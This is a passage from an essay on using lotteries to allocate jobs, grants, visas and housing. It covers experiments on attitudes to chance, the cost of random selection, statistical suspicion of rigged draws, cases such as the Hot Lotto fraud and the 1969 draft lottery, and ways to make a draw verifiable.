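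Expecting to win a contest explains at most part of why people prefer it. It did not explain the preference in 2021, when only about half of the participants thought they would do better under the alternative than in the lottery. In 2023 it probably explains part of the result, because 73% of the people offered rock-paper-scissors expected to win at it, while 56% expected to win the lottery. But 63% of those who expected to win only in the lottery still voted for rock-paper-scissors, against what they believed to be their own financial interest.

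#### Choosing one's own bet

Bouacida and Foucart also varied whether people chose their own moves and bets or had these assigned to them. The lottery was chosen by 39% of people when the researchers assigned the bets and by 50% when people could choose odd or even themselves. Choosing could not improve anyone's chances, because every sequence was equally likely to win. Letting people choose also raised support for the two contests by seven points, but made no difference to support for the time code.

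These effects add up. When people could choose their moves in rock-paper-scissors but not their lottery bets, 74% chose rock-paper-scissors. When they could choose their bets but the researchers assigned their moves, only 51% did. Much of what looks like a dislike of chance may therefore be a dislike of having no part in the process. That fits Keren and Teigen's suggestion that a coin toss feels like giving up control. It would also explain why so many of the workers in the 2020 pilot avoided the computer's coin toss. In Bouacida and Foucart's follow-up, 89 people could call heads or tails in five rounds against the computer, and only 42% chose rock-paper-scissors.

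Another result suggests that people don't need to believe that the best player wins to choose rock-paper-scissors over a lottery. In one version of the experiment in the 2021 working paper, participants chose their rock-paper-scissors moves and then learned that the money would go to the half with the *fewest* wins. Depending on whether they could also choose their lottery bets, 59% or 73% still voted for rock-paper-scissors, almost exactly as many as when the winners got the money. Perhaps they valued taking part in a familiar game more than rewarding skill, but Bouacida and Foucart concede that participants may have overlooked such an odd rule.

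High stakes cannot be the only cause of resistance to lotteries if many people avoid one over $1.60. Nor can the wish to hold officials to account, since no official was involved. But the resistance was fairly mild at these low stakes. The lottery with chosen bets got half the votes, about the same as the coin toss between a play and a concert in Keren and Teigen's study. Higher stakes could still make the resistance much stronger.

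The abstract of *Rituals of Reason* advises anyone who needs a random tie-breaker to use an equally unpredictable procedure that is not openly a lottery, and to give participants control over it. Elster would object to the first part, since he thinks the basic reason for using lotteries is honesty about what reason cannot settle, and a random contest that everyone takes for a test of merit hides the fact that reason did not settle the choice. Letting claimants choose their own numbers in an open lottery gives them control without hiding this, and it won over about one voter in ten in the 2021 experiment.

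### What a draw costs the decision maker

In these experiments the lottery was as good as any other way of choosing the winners, because nobody deserved the money more than anyone else. An employer who tosses a coin between a stronger and a weaker candidate risks passing over the stronger one, and Singh and colleagues provide a way to calculate the loss.

They start from the fact that a decision maker never observes merit directly. Grades, reviews and interviews provide evidence, from which the decision maker can estimate how likely each candidate is to be the best, among the best two, and so on. A ranking rule is φ-fair (φ is the Greek letter phi, here a number from 0 to 1) if, for every candidate *x* and every position *k*,

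P(the rule puts *x* in the top *k*) ≥ φ × P(*x* really is among the *k* best).

Suppose the evidence gives Omar a 40% chance of being the best candidate. When φ is 1, the rule must put him first at least 40% of the time. When φ is 0.5, 20% is enough, and when φ is 0 there is no minimum.

The best-guess ranking, which sorts candidates by their expected merit, serves the decision maker best. It always puts the same person first, even if that person's lead is tiny. Singh and colleagues make the ranking fully fair by sampling. A computer draws one possible merit for each candidate from the range the evidence allows, then sorts the candidates by these numbers. A candidate with a 40% chance of being the best then comes first 40% of the time. As a compromise, the decision maker can use the sampled ranking with probability φ and the best-guess ranking otherwise. This mixture is always at least φ-fair.

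Suppose the employer predicts how well two candidates, Ruth and Omar, will perform on a 100-point scale, and Ruth's prediction is *d* points higher. If the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, each prediction will be off by more than 10 points about one time in three. The error in the difference between the two predictions then has a standard deviation of about 14 points, and from this and *d* the employer can calculate *p*, the probability that Ruth is better. Sampling gives Omar the job with probability 1 − *p*, and the employer loses *d* points on average each time it does. The expected loss is therefore (1 − *p*) × *d*, compared with *d*/2 for a fair coin and φ × (1 − *p*) × *d* for the compromise rule.

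| Ruth's expected lead (*d*) | Chance that Ruth is better (*p*) | Cost of a coin toss | Cost of sampling | Cost of the compromise, φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 92% | 10.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 points | 76% | 5.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 points | 64% | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 1 point | 53% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The coin toss loses half of Ruth's lead on average, so it loses half a point when she leads by one. Sampling loses little at either end of the table, because it rarely picks Omar when Ruth is far ahead, and the choice matters little when they are nearly level. In this example, sampling never loses more than about 2.4 points on average.

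The loss from a draw also grows with the value of each point. When hiring a surgeon, where a point might mean a patient's life, half a point is a lot to give up. So Singh and colleagues are right that high stakes increase the loss from a draw, even if the candidates are no easier to tell apart.

Sometimes a decision maker loses nothing by using a fair draw. Singh and colleagues imagine three candidates for two equally valuable places. The first certainly has a merit of 1, and each of the others has an even chance of 1 or 0. As long as the first candidate gets a place, the decision maker can draw lots for everything else without loss. They calculate that this can achieve a φ of 6/7.

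In other cases the fair rule chooses far worse candidates, because the definition considers only who is better, not by how much. In another of their examples, a job site knows that one candidate has a merit of 1. It also knows that one person in a group of minority candidates is very slightly better, but not which one, and that the others have no merit. The fair rule never recommends the known candidate, because he is certainly not the best. It picks at random from the group, so if the group has ten people, it picks someone with no merit nine times out of ten. Singh and colleagues see an advantage in this, since such bad picks give the site a strong reason to find out more about the minority candidates. That may work for a site with years to improve its data, but an employer who has to fill a post this week would probably just get a bad employee.

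#### Films and conference papers

Singh and colleagues also measured how much sampling reduces ranking quality, using a well-known collection of real film ratings. They ranked random sets of 40 films from the same genre using only a tenth of the ratings, so it was often uncertain which films were better. The sampled ranking scored less than one percentage point below the best-guess ranking on a standard measure of how well a ranking puts the best items near the top. The loss was 2% in the most extreme conditions they tried, which they note the industry would regard as substantial, though not catastrophic.

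For their second test, they built a system that recommended papers to people attending KDD 2020, a data-mining conference held online. It randomly assigned each of its 461 users either a best-guess ranking or a sampled one. Sampling roughly halved the number of papers in the least-seen group. Users looked at about 10.8 pages of recommendations on average with either ranking. Those with sampled rankings read fewer abstracts (2.7 each versus 3.7) and put fewer papers in their calendars (0.9 versus 1.4), but saved more bookmarks.

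None of these differences was statistically significant, and Singh and colleagues conclude that fairness did not appear to make users much worse off, but the trial was too small to show this. If the 28% drop in abstracts read was real, most people who run a website would consider it serious.

Both tests also concern long lists, where an item that misses first place can still come second or third and get some attention, whereas a single job goes to only one candidate. The tests therefore show that draws can do little harm in the kind of setting where people already accept them, but they provide little evidence about hiring.

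### Drawing lots among near-ties

For single jobs and places, lotteries are most promising when candidates are almost level. Singh and colleagues give the example of two applicants with grade averages of 3.91 and 3.90. They argue that choosing the 3.91 is essentially a random way to break a tie, but one that gives the employer a defensible rule. They suspect that many decision makers care more about making defensible decisions than fair ones.

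Elster makes a similar point about generals. In some battles the best strategy is to choose the plan of attack at random, so that the enemy cannot predict it. But a general who loses after rolling dice will have trouble explaining this to an inquiry, and may be blamed even if the decision was good. He may therefore prefer a worse plan that he can justify.

Elster thinks that rejected applicants have a right to equal concern and respect, but not to an evaluation so detailed that it costs more than it is worth. Jain and colleagues argue that when many employers or lenders rely on similar machine learning models, a strict ranking can shut out the same person everywhere because of a small difference that might just be model error. If each employer or lender drew lots among applicants with close scores, that person would probably succeed somewhere.

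The obvious objection to choosing between nearly equal candidates by lottery is that small differences add up. Suppose a hospital system chooses between two patients for each kidney, and the transplant is 2 percentage points more likely to succeed in one than in the other. Tossing a coin instead of choosing the patient with the better odds lowers the success rate by one percentage point on average, which means about ten more failures over a thousand transplants. This objection is much weaker when the estimates are unreliable. A difference of 0.01 in grade average, for instance, may depend on who marked one exam, so an employer should expect almost no difference in performance.

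More is lost, and the loss is easier to see, when the lottery includes people with clearly weaker claims. Elster discusses a version of Broome's weighted lottery in which ten kidneys must go to some of twenty patients. Ten are old and would live five years with a transplant, and ten are young and would live twenty. If chances are proportional to these figures, an old patient has one chance in five and a young patient four in five. On average, two kidneys go to old patients and eight to young ones, for a total of 170 years of life. Giving all ten to the young would provide 200. Elster tentatively opposes the weighted lottery because the young patients who lost would find it monstrously unjust. Broome would reply that giving the old no chance ignores their claims completely.

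Another objection is that a decision maker who draws lots has to ignore a ranking it already has. Elster imagines a teacher who randomly gives a B to one in ten of the papers that deserve an A, to make the students with real Bs feel better. He thinks that some students with Bs would insist on the correct grade. The applicant with the 3.91 may feel the same way about a draw against the applicant with the 3.90. The teacher knows which papers deserve an A, however, whereas nobody knows that the 3.91 is the better candidate. But the applicant may not see it that way, particularly if other employers use the grades.

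#### Effort and research grants

Merit rules also reward effort. Elster warns that nobody has a reason to prepare for a position that is assigned at random, and he believes this is why families have not chosen a single heir by lot. An eldest son who knows he will inherit the farm can learn how to run it. But rewards can encourage wasted effort. Elster suggests that a lottery for medical school might stop people from spending years collecting points for admission. Under a strict ranking, the step from 3.90 to 3.91 can decide a whole career, so people will work hard for it even if it makes them no better at the job. In the example of Ruth and Omar, under sampling, a one-point improvement from a tie raises the chance of being hired by only about three percentage points.

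Research grants have become the main test of these arguments. *Rituals of Reason* cites several studies in which reviewers' rankings of projects of similar quality were about as good as random. Writing and reviewing proposals also takes a great deal of time, so some researchers have proposed drawing lots among all that are good enough, perhaps after funding the very best. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery for its Explorer grants since 2013, and the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany has also used one. Most funders have been unwilling to do the same.

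Elster had already rejected a purely random system in 1987. He accepted that peer review was costly and unreliable, but pointed out that different people would apply if they knew chance decided everything. A partial lottery largely avoids this problem because reviewers still turn away weak proposals. But it reduces the reward for making a good proposal slightly better, which is a loss only if the extra work improves the research and not just the application.

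A partial lottery also needs boundaries. Suppose that a funder pays for every proposal that scores above 90, rejects every one below 80, and gives those in between a 40% chance. A score of 79.9 now gets nothing, and a score of 80 gets a 40% chance, even though the reviewers cannot tell the two apart. At 90, the chance jumps from 40% to 100%. The lottery has divided one large arbitrary step into two smaller ones. Sampling avoids steps because a slightly higher score always brings a slightly higher chance. However, it will occasionally fund a proposal that most reviewers thought was poor, and funders may find that harder to explain than a fixed boundary.

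#### Weighted visas

The American government decided to change its lottery for H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers, because a draw with equal chances can pass over stronger candidates. Employers ask for far more of these visas than the law allows, and for years the government gave each of their registrations the same chance. In December 2025 the Department of Homeland Security announced a weighted lottery, in which a registration gets one to four entries depending on how the offered wage compares with the usual pay for that occupation in that area. The department said it wanted to favour more skilled and better-paid workers while leaving employers some chance at every wage level.

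If one registration at the top wage level and one at the bottom competed for a single visa, the top one would now win 80% of the time instead of 50%. If the department is right about which worker is more valuable, the expected loss from the draw falls from half the difference in their value to a fifth. The change fits the cost argument well. Registrations at the same wage level still have equal chances, and the government did not object to chance itself.

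The weights are a crude measure of merit, however, because they compare each wage only with others in the same occupation. An experienced worker in a poorly paid field can get four entries while a beginner who earns more in another field gets one. The change is also not good evidence about what claimants will accept. *Rituals of Reason* points out that the people who need such visas are not American citizens, so their preferences have little influence on whether the American public accepts the procedure.

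## Why people suspect that a single draw was rigged

An employer that loses in the H-1B draw has to trust that the government's computer gave its registration the announced chance, since honest draws produce losers too. Omar has the same problem if an employer tosses a coin between him and Ruth in another room and reports that Ruth won. He can't tell from her win whether the toss was fixed in her favor, because an honest toss would also pick her half the time.

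In testimony he drafted in 1970 for a Senate hearing on the American draft lottery, the statistician John Tukey wrote that "randomness does not lie in the appearance of a single result" (quoted in Johnson, Dawes and Conley, *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?*, 2019). He thought that judging a coin requires knowing its weight and size and how often it lands each way, none of which can be learned from one toss. A single result can still give people more or less reason for suspicion, depending on who won and how unlikely the win was.

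### How much a win should raise suspicion

Let *s* be the probability, before the draw, that somebody has rigged it for one particular entrant, and let *p* be that entrant's chance of winning an honest draw. The entrant can win through rigging, which has probability *s*, or honestly, which has probability (1 − *s*) × *p*. Once the entrant has won, the probability that rigging explains the win is

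*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*).

Suppose Ruth, the manager's niece, is in a draw with 99 other people, and Omar thinks there is a 5% chance that the manager has fixed it for her. In 10,000 such draws, she would win all 500 of the fixed ones and about 95 of the 9,500 honest ones. Since 500 of her 595 wins would come from cheating, Omar's suspicion should rise from 5% to about 84% if she wins. In a coin toss against Omar alone, she would win about 4,750 of the honest tosses, so a win should raise his suspicion only to about 9.5%.

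| Suspicion before the draw (*s*) | After winning a coin toss | After beating 99 others | After beating 9,999 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 9% | 91% |
| 1% | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 84% | 99.8% |

The formula ignores the chance that somebody rigged the draw for a different entrant, which would push these figures up slightly.

A win raises suspicion only when the winner is someone the organiser had a reason to favour. Suppose Omar thinks there is a 5% chance that somebody has rigged a draw among a hundred people, but has no idea for whom. The 5% is spread evenly, at 0.05% for each entrant, so whoever wins, the probability of rigging is still 5%.

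This reasoning is easy to misuse after the draw. A disappointed loser may find that the winner went to the same school as the organiser and think this too much of a coincidence. But if twenty of the hundred entrants had some connection of that sort, an honest draw would produce a "suspicious" winner one time in five. If the 5% is spread over those twenty people, a win by one of them raises the probability of rigging only to about a fifth, not to 84%. The right value of *s* is the one Omar would have given that person before he knew who had won.

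### What a long record can show

Singh and colleagues say that statistical tools can keep a decision maker honest when draws repeat, but not how many draws this takes. The answer depends on how badly the coin is biased. Suppose an auditor uses a test that wrongly accuses an honest coin 5% of the time, and wants an 80% chance of catching a crooked one. If the coin favours one side with probability *q*, the number of tosses needed is roughly

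*n* = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(*q*(1 − *q*))) / (*q* − 0.5))².

It takes about 194 tosses to detect a coin that favours one side 60% of the time, and about 783 to detect one that does so 55% of the time, because halving the bias roughly quadruples the number of tosses needed. With one free lunch a day in the canteen, that is more than six months for the 60% coin and more than two years for the 55% coin. The hundred lunches that Ruth and Omar toss for would reveal the 60% bias slightly less than half the time. An employer who fills one such job a year would need almost two centuries to detect it. Only a large bias can be detected quickly. If Ruth wins every toss, six tosses are enough, since an honest coin gives all six to the same person only about 3% of the time.

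The auditor also has to compare the right groups. A hospital might give men and women equal shares of its kidneys while steering some to relatives of its donors, and nobody would notice unless the records showed who the relatives were.

Worse, even a long record would not expose a cook who cheats only on an important toss. Suppose the cook tosses honestly for all hundred lunches and then rigs a single toss for a promotion so that Ruth wins. That adds half a win, on average, to her expected total of about fifty, while luck typically moves the total by five, so no test on totals can detect it. The honest tosses may even help the cook cheat, since people who have watched a hundred fair tosses are less likely to inspect the next one.

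A good record in draws for small prizes can show that the equipment works, because a lopsided coin is lopsided whatever the prize. It can also show that the organiser doesn't cheat habitually. But it is only weak evidence that the organiser wouldn't cheat once for a valuable prize.

### The Hot Lotto fraud

Eddie Tipton rigged state lotteries in the United States in much this way. He directed security at the Multi-State Lottery Association, which supplied several states with the computers that generated their winning numbers. In December 2010 he bought a ticket for the Hot Lotto game in a Des Moines convenience store, and it won a jackpot of about $16 million. The lottery never paid, because the claim looked suspicious. More than four years later, as Lynch (2015) reported, the head of the Iowa Lottery told state legislators that it was still "a key question" whether Tipton had been lucky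 or had cheated.

The formula shows why the ticket looked so suspicious. Suppose an honest ticket had one chance in ten million of winning, and that before the draw a cautious observer would have given only a one in a million chance that the security director had rigged it for himself. His win would raise the probability of rigging to about 91%. The same win by an ordinary customer, whom nobody had any particular reason to suspect, would not be evidence of rigging.

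Investigators found the proof in a lottery machine, not in the numbers drawn. According to Sophos' *Forensics uncover how brothers rigged the lottery* (2016), the malicious software normally deleted itself, but investigators found one computer where it hadn't. A file there differed from the version auditors had checked. The extra code took over the random number generator on three particular days of the year, if the draw also fell on one of two weekdays and after a certain time. The ABA Journal reported that somebody had installed the code after a security firm audited the machine, which Wisconsin had used. Investigators reran old draws on it and got the same winning numbers. One of those draws, in 2008, had allegedly paid $2 million to a friend of Tipton's.

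The game held two draws a week, or 104 a year, and on average less than one of them fell on the three fixed dates when the machine was rigged. A statistician who tested every number the machine had ever produced would have found almost no sign of rigging. The rigged numbers would not have looked odd either, since an honest machine is equally likely to pick any combination.

A court convicted Tipton in 2015. Fox Business' *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long* reports that the Iowa Supreme Court overturned the conviction in June 2017 because the investigation had taken too long. This made little practical difference, because he had already agreed to plead guilty to a charge covering the wider scheme. The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, reported that he received a sentence of up to 25 years. The fraud was proven, but settling the case took more than six years and depended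 on an error in Tipton's own software.

### Why higher stakes raise both cheating and suspicion

Rigging a draw raises one entrant's chance of winning from *p* to certainty. If the prize is worth *V* and the cheat has a chance *c* of being caught and losing *L*, cheating is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *cL*. Rigging a coin toss for a lunch gains half a lunch on average, and no sensible person would risk a job for that. Rigging a draw for a house or a jackpot can be worth a great deal of risk. The chance of being caught is also lower in a single draw, because an auditor has no series of results to test.

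A reasonable outsider can work this out too, so *s* should rise with the stakes. Valuable goods also usually attract more entrants, which lowers *p*. Both changes raise the final suspicion. If Omar thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the cook rigged today's lunch draw for Ruth, her win raises it to one in five hundred, which is still negligible. If he has a 5% suspicion that a draw for a job with a hundred applicants was rigged for one of them, that person's win raises it to 84%. He also has more reason to act on his suspicion about the job, since an inquiry into a lost lunch would take more trouble than the lunch is worth.

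The argument is not conclusive, because organisers also guard valuable draws more carefully. A jackpot has auditors and a security director, which the canteen draw lacks. It is hard to say whether these precautions offset the larger temptation, and in Tipton's case the security director was the cheat. Officials have long expected suspicion when lives are at stake. *Randomization and Social Affairs* (Fienberg, 1971) describes how officials running the 1917 American draft lottery published men's serial numbers several days before the draw, so that nobody could accuse them of assigning favourable numbers afterwards. The Secretary of War promised to preserve "all those appearances of fairness" the country would need.

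### The badly mixed draft lottery of 1969

The draft lottery that brought in Tukey went wrong, though as far as is known nobody tried to cheat. On 1 December 1969, officials drew 366 capsules from a glass bowl on live television, each holding one date of the year. The army would call men in the order their birthdays were drawn, until it had enough. President Nixon wanted the draw to replace the wide discretion of local boards, which had conscripted poor and Black men at higher rates.

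Within weeks, statisticians noticed that men with birthdays late in the year had tended to get low numbers, which the army would call first. In a fair draw, each month's average number should be near 183.5. January's average was 201 and May's was 208, but November's was 149 and December's was 122. Starr (1997), in *Nonrandom Risk*, makes a simpler comparison. Of the 183 dates in the second half of the year, 109 got numbers in the lower half, compared with 74 of the 183 dates in the first half. Fewer than one fair draw in 2,000 would produce a split this uneven. The correlation between date and number was −0.226, also far stronger than chance would plausibly produce.

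Fienberg reprints an account of how the capsules were mixed and drawn, which the official in charge told him was basically correct. Two officers put the January capsules in a box, then added February's and pushed them into January's with a cardboard divider, and so on through the year. By the end they had mixed January's capsules with the others eleven times and December's once. One of the officers shook the box several times and carried it up three flights of stairs. After it came back down, an official poured the capsules into the bowl, where nobody stirred them, and the people drawing mostly took capsules from the top.

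Statisticians found this single draw faulty, which doesn't contradict Tukey because the draw put 366 dates in order and so contained many comparisons, whereas a coin toss contains one. It also mattered that people knew how the officers had loaded the box. Every order of 366 dates is equally improbable in an honest draw, so the improbability of the order proves nothing. The slope towards December is strong evidence of bad mixing because capsules loaded by month and poorly mixed would produce it.

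Judging a draw is much harder without that knowledge, as a smaller draw on the same day shows. Officials also drew the 26 letters of the alphabet to rank men with the same birthday by their initials. Ten of the first thirteen letters drawn were from the second half of the alphabet, N to Z. A fair draw gives a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 1.7% of the time. Starr leaves the question of whether this was bias as an exercise for students. The cause might be the same poor mixing or just luck, since anyone who searches a result for enough patterns will find one that unlikely.

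The officials had less excuse for the birthdays, because a similar problem had occurred in the 1940 lottery. Officials had poured 9,000 numbered capsules into a bowl about a hundred at a time, and no number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws. Two Chicago academics publicised the problem, and the head of the draft conceded it in his report to the President. For the next draw, in July 1970, officials took advice from Tukey and other statisticians and used random number tables to decide the order in which capsules went in. Starr found no sign of bias in the results.

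### The annulled housing lottery in Addis Ababa

A random draw can also be unfair if somebody has tampered with the list of entrants. On 9 July 2022 the city of Addis Ababa held a lottery for about 25,500 subsidised flats, open to people who had been saving for them under the 20/80 and 40/60 schemes. Addis Insight's *Addis Ababa City Administration to investigate irregularities on 20/80 and 40/60 condominiums* (2022) reports that the city at first defended the draw, saying that its software was certified and that more than two dozen observers and experts had taken part.

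A few days later the mayor cancelled the result. The list should have held 79,000 savers but held 172,000 names, according to Addis Insight's *The Addis Ababa City Administration has rejected the 20/80 and 40/60 condominium* (2022). If every name had the same chance, the 93,000 extra names cut a genuine saver's chance of a flat from about 32% to about 15%, and about 13,800 flats would have gone to people not entitled to enter. Finding the extra names required comparing the list with the banks' records of savers, because a test for randomness could not have detected them.

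Addis Standard's *Addis City Admin annuls public housing lotto due to ‘intrusive tech thuggery’* also reports that the letter certifying the software, supposedly from the government's Information Network Security Administration, was not authentic, and that people had had access to the data for five days. Ten city officials, including the software's developers, were under investigation. The padded list is well attested, but the guilt of those ten people is not, because this is the city's account and not a court's verdict.

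The city held another draw on 15 November 2022, with the mayor in attendance, according to FBC's *Addis Ababa transfers 25,791 20/80, 40/60 condo houses to winners* (2022). INSA (2022) announced that it had written the new software itself and that the relevant bodies had tested and approved it. This was no doubt an improvement, but the city had said much the same about the first draw, and savers still had to take the agency's word for it, as they had taken the city's in July.

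### How often people play favourites

It is hard to estimate *s* from these cases, since nobody knows how many rigged draws go undiscovered. Experiments can at least measure how readily people favour someone when a fair method is available. For *Implementing (Un)fair Procedures?* (2019), Schmidt and Trautmann recruited 876 people, mostly students, at Heidelberg and Frankfurt, and put them in groups of three. One person, the allocator, had to give €8 to one of the others and €2 to the third. The allocator had no proper reason to prefer either, but all three had answered five questions about politics, such as whether they supported quotas for women in companies, and the allocator saw the answers. The two recipients could then pay a few cents to raise or lower the allocator's earnings.

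In the basic version, one recipient's answers were closer to the allocator's in 28 groups, and that recipient got the €8 in 25 of them (89%). On a scale from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair), the allocators rated their own procedure 2.45, while allocators in a separate condition, where a computer drew at random, rated that procedure 4.03. Nearly all the allocators in the basic version said that the answers had influenced them, but only about half said they had favoured someone on purpose.

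Schmidt and Trautmann then tried several changes, all of which left the allocator free to play favourites.

| What changed | Closer person's chance of the €8 | Losers who thought the allocator had favoured someone on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (basic version) | 89% | 29 of 40 |
| Everybody in the group saw everybody's answers | 94% | 20 of 41 |
| The allocator could privately set the odds of a computer draw | 62% | 27 of 41 |
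| The allocator could publicly hand the choice to a 50–50 draw, at no cost | 65% | 4 of 17 after a handover, 17 of 23 otherwise |
| The allocator could privately decline to see the answers | 83% | 28 of 48 |
| The allocator could publicly decline to see the answers | 69% | not reported for those who declined |

The counts for the public 50–50 draw also include groups in which the handover cost the allocator money.

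Transparency did not reduce favouritism. Each allocator made only one choice, so nobody could prove that politics had decided it. Private and public draws both helped a lot. With the private draw, almost half of the allocators who had a closer recipient set the odds at exactly even, and only four of 27 made that person's win certain. When handing over the choice publicly was free, 70% did so, but only 32.5% would pay €0.50 for it and 20% would pay €1. The option not to look at the answers worked badly in private, where only six of 48 allocators took it, and better in public, where 23 of 44 did.

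The private and public draws reduced favouritism by about the same amount, but the public draw reduced suspicion far more. Recipients knew that the private draw existed but never learned the odds the allocator had set, and two-thirds of the losers suspected favouritism, almost as many as when there was no draw. After the public draw, fewer than a quarter of the losers did. Winners suspected favouritism at similar rates, 22 of 41 after the private draw and five of 17 after the public one, so losing was not the main cause of suspicion. The groups are small, and the allocators who chose the public draw may have differed from the rest, though the recipients had no part in that choice.

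Some of this suspicion was unfounded. A little over half of the allocators with the private draw had set exactly even odds, so at least about eight of the 27 suspicious losers had lost a fair draw. Four losers even suspected the allocators who had publicly given up the choice. Similarly, two applicants in Rio de Janeiro passed on rumours about a lottery that most interviewees thought honest.

Keren and Teigen's students liked the coin better when one of the patients was the doctor's relative, because a coin prevents a biased person from choosing. The private draw offers that protection only to people who trust whoever runs it. Losers in Heidelberg and Frankfurt paid to take an average of €0.67 from allocators who had kept the choice for themselves, and to add an average of €0.26 to the earnings of those who had handed it to the public draw.

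## Ways to make a single draw checkable

Omar can't tell from one result whether the employer's toss was honest, but he can learn a lot by watching the toss. Singh and colleagues are right that an outsider can hardly verify a single random decision when the employer draws in private and announces a winner. But an employer can also hold a checkable draw, in which outsiders can confirm that the organiser followed the announced procedure.

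Heaton (2019), in *ROBERT*, discusses how a researcher running a medical trial may be tempted to give her new treatment to the most promising patients. Heaton splits random assignment into two steps, producing an unpredictable sequence and then using it to assign the patients. A draw for a job also needs a list of entrants before either step. To check the draw, an outsider has to know who was on the list, where the random number came from and how that number picked the winner.

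### Drawing in front of witnesses

If the employer tosses the coin in front of Omar, Omar can see that the result came from the coin. He can't see whether the coin is fair, but he can protect himself by calling heads or tails while it is in the air. If he calls at random, he has a 50% chance of winning even with a two-headed coin, because the employer can't know what he will call.

When names are drawn from a bowl, witnesses can count the slips and see somebody mix them, but they may not notice that the mixing is poor, as happened in the 1969 U.S. draft lottery.

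Claimants can also draw for themselves. The charity GiveDirectly arranged this for about 10,000 households in the Kiryandongo refugee settlement in Uganda, each due to receive about $1,000. Paying everyone at once might have caused inflation, so the charity spread the payments over about two years and used a lottery to put the households into 24 groups. IDinsight, the research organisation that evaluated the programme, helped design the lottery.

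IDinsight assigned the groups by having each household draw its own number from a bucket of 24 ping-pong balls. A computer draw would have been cheaper, but the settlement housed more than 15 ethnic groups, some of them divided by the civil war in South Sudan, and the organisers worried that a hidden draw would cause conflict. They also considered the faster option of letting community leaders draw for everyone, but the leaders advised against it. The staff chose balls because paper slips mix badly, covered the bucket with cloth so that nobody could peek, and shook it after every draw. They ran up to 14 lotteries at once beside the monthly food distribution and finished in eight days.

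The staff put each ball back before the next draw. Leaving the drawn balls out until all 24 had gone would have made the groups equal, and every place in the queue would still have had the same chance of every number before the drawing began. But the last person in each round would have reached into a bucket that held a single ball, and the organisers worried about how that person would react. Putting the balls back made the group sizes only slightly uneven. With 10,000 households, each group would have about 417, give or take 20 or so.

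People who draw their own ball know that nobody picked a number for them, but they can't watch the other thirteen buckets or tell whether a member of staff let a friend look under the cloth. The organisers also had only one try, since IDinsight warns that people who had drawn number 1 would protest if they had to draw again. The staff therefore rehearsed the queue but not the lottery.

About 90% of participants in a later survey called the lottery fair, and 85% called it the fairest approach possible. People with late numbers were less positive, but more accepting than IDinsight had expected. But every household was going to get the money, and the draw decided only when. The survey also had no comparison group of households assigned privately by computer.

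### A number that nobody involved controls

When claimants can't all attend a draw, the organiser can take the random number, or seed, from a source that nobody involved controls, such as a state lottery. Rio de Janeiro did this in its housing draws, and Bouacida and Foucart did it in their experiments.

Suppose an employer has 300 equally good applicants for one job. On Monday it publishes a list that numbers them from 0 to 299. It announces that it will divide Wednesday's five-digit state lottery number by 300 and hire the applicant whose number matches the remainder. If the lottery draws 48,217, the employer hires applicant 217, and anyone can repeat the division.

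The chances are not quite equal, because the 100,000 possible lottery numbers don't divide evenly by 300. Applicants 0 to 99 each win on 334 numbers and the others on 333. The difference hardly matters here, but with a three-digit lottery number the first hundred applicants would each have four winning numbers and the others only three.

This method proves that the employer could not have known the winner when it published the list. It proves nothing if the employer publishes the list or the rule after Wednesday, because the employer could then put Ruth in place 217. It also fails if somebody has rigged the state lottery, as Tipton did, but to fix one hire that way, the cheat would need an accomplice inside the lottery, which would take a lot of effort.

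#### Commit and reveal

Two people who distrust each other can produce a random number without any outside source. Ruth and Omar could each name a number, with Ruth winning if the sum is even and Omar if it is odd. They would have to choose without knowing each other's numbers, because otherwise whoever went second could choose the winner.

The solution, known as commit and reveal, is for both of them to fix their numbers before either discloses one. They could use sealed envelopes, or a cryptographic hash function, which is a public formula that turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, but nobody can in practice find a second text with that fingerprint, or work back from the fingerprint to a text that is hard to guess. The procedure has five steps:

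1. Ruth writes "Ruth, 37" followed by a long string of random characters, and Omar writes "Omar, 64" followed by a string of his own.
2. Each sends the other only the fingerprint of the text.
3. When both fingerprints have arrived, each sends the full text.
4. Each computes the fingerprint of the text that the other sent and checks that it matches.
5. They add the numbers. The sum is 101, which is odd, so Omar wins.

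Without the random characters, Omar could compute the fingerprints of "Ruth, 0" to "Ruth, 99" and see which one Ruth had sent. The names prevent Ruth from waiting for Omar's fingerprint, sending the same one back and later repeating his text, which would always make the sum even.

Omar has to trust only his own choice. If he picks an even number with probability one half, and Ruth picks one with any probability *r*, the sum is even with probability *r*/2 + (1 − *r*)/2, which is always one half. Similarly, in a larger group, if one member chooses at random and keeps the number secret until the reveal, the result is random even if all the others conspire. An onlooker gets less assurance, because Ruth and Omar could have agreed on both numbers beforehand.

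The method is weakest at the last reveal. Suppose Ruth sends her text first and Omar sees that he has lost. He could claim his computer crashed and ask to start again. If Ruth agrees to one more round, his chance of winning rises from 50% to 75%. They can prevent this by agreeing at the start that anyone who fails to reveal loses.

That rule works less well with a hundred claimants, because someone who gives up their own chance can still help a friend. If the others leave out any missing number, the last person to reveal can choose between two random results by revealing or withholding their own, which gives the friend about a 2% chance of winning instead of 1%.

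#### Randomness beacons

A randomness beacon is a public service that issues a random number at fixed times, with a digital signature that proves its source. The American standards agency NIST has run one that issues a number every minute. The employer could announce on Monday that it will use the number issued at noon on Friday. Beacons are more convenient than state lotteries, and their numbers are so long that uneven remainders have almost no effect on the odds.

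The signature proves that the number came from the beacon, but the beacon's operator could still have known or chosen it in advance. Some beacons reduce this risk by having several organisations produce each number jointly, so that no single one can choose it. Anyone can watch a ball come out of a bucket, but most claimants would have to rely on an expert to check a digital signature.

### Cheating with an honest number

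A cheat who can't change the random number can still pad the list of entrants, as happened in Addis Ababa. If the organiser publishes the list, genuine entrants can check that they appear on it once, but they usually can't identify the names that don't belong there without an independent record.

An organiser can also secretly give some entrants extra weight. If a program counts Ruth's name twice among a hundred applicants, her chance rises from 1% to just under 2%, and nobody could tell from the result. To rule this out, the organiser can publish the program, the seed and each person's number of entries, so that anyone can rerun the draw and check whether it picks the same winner.

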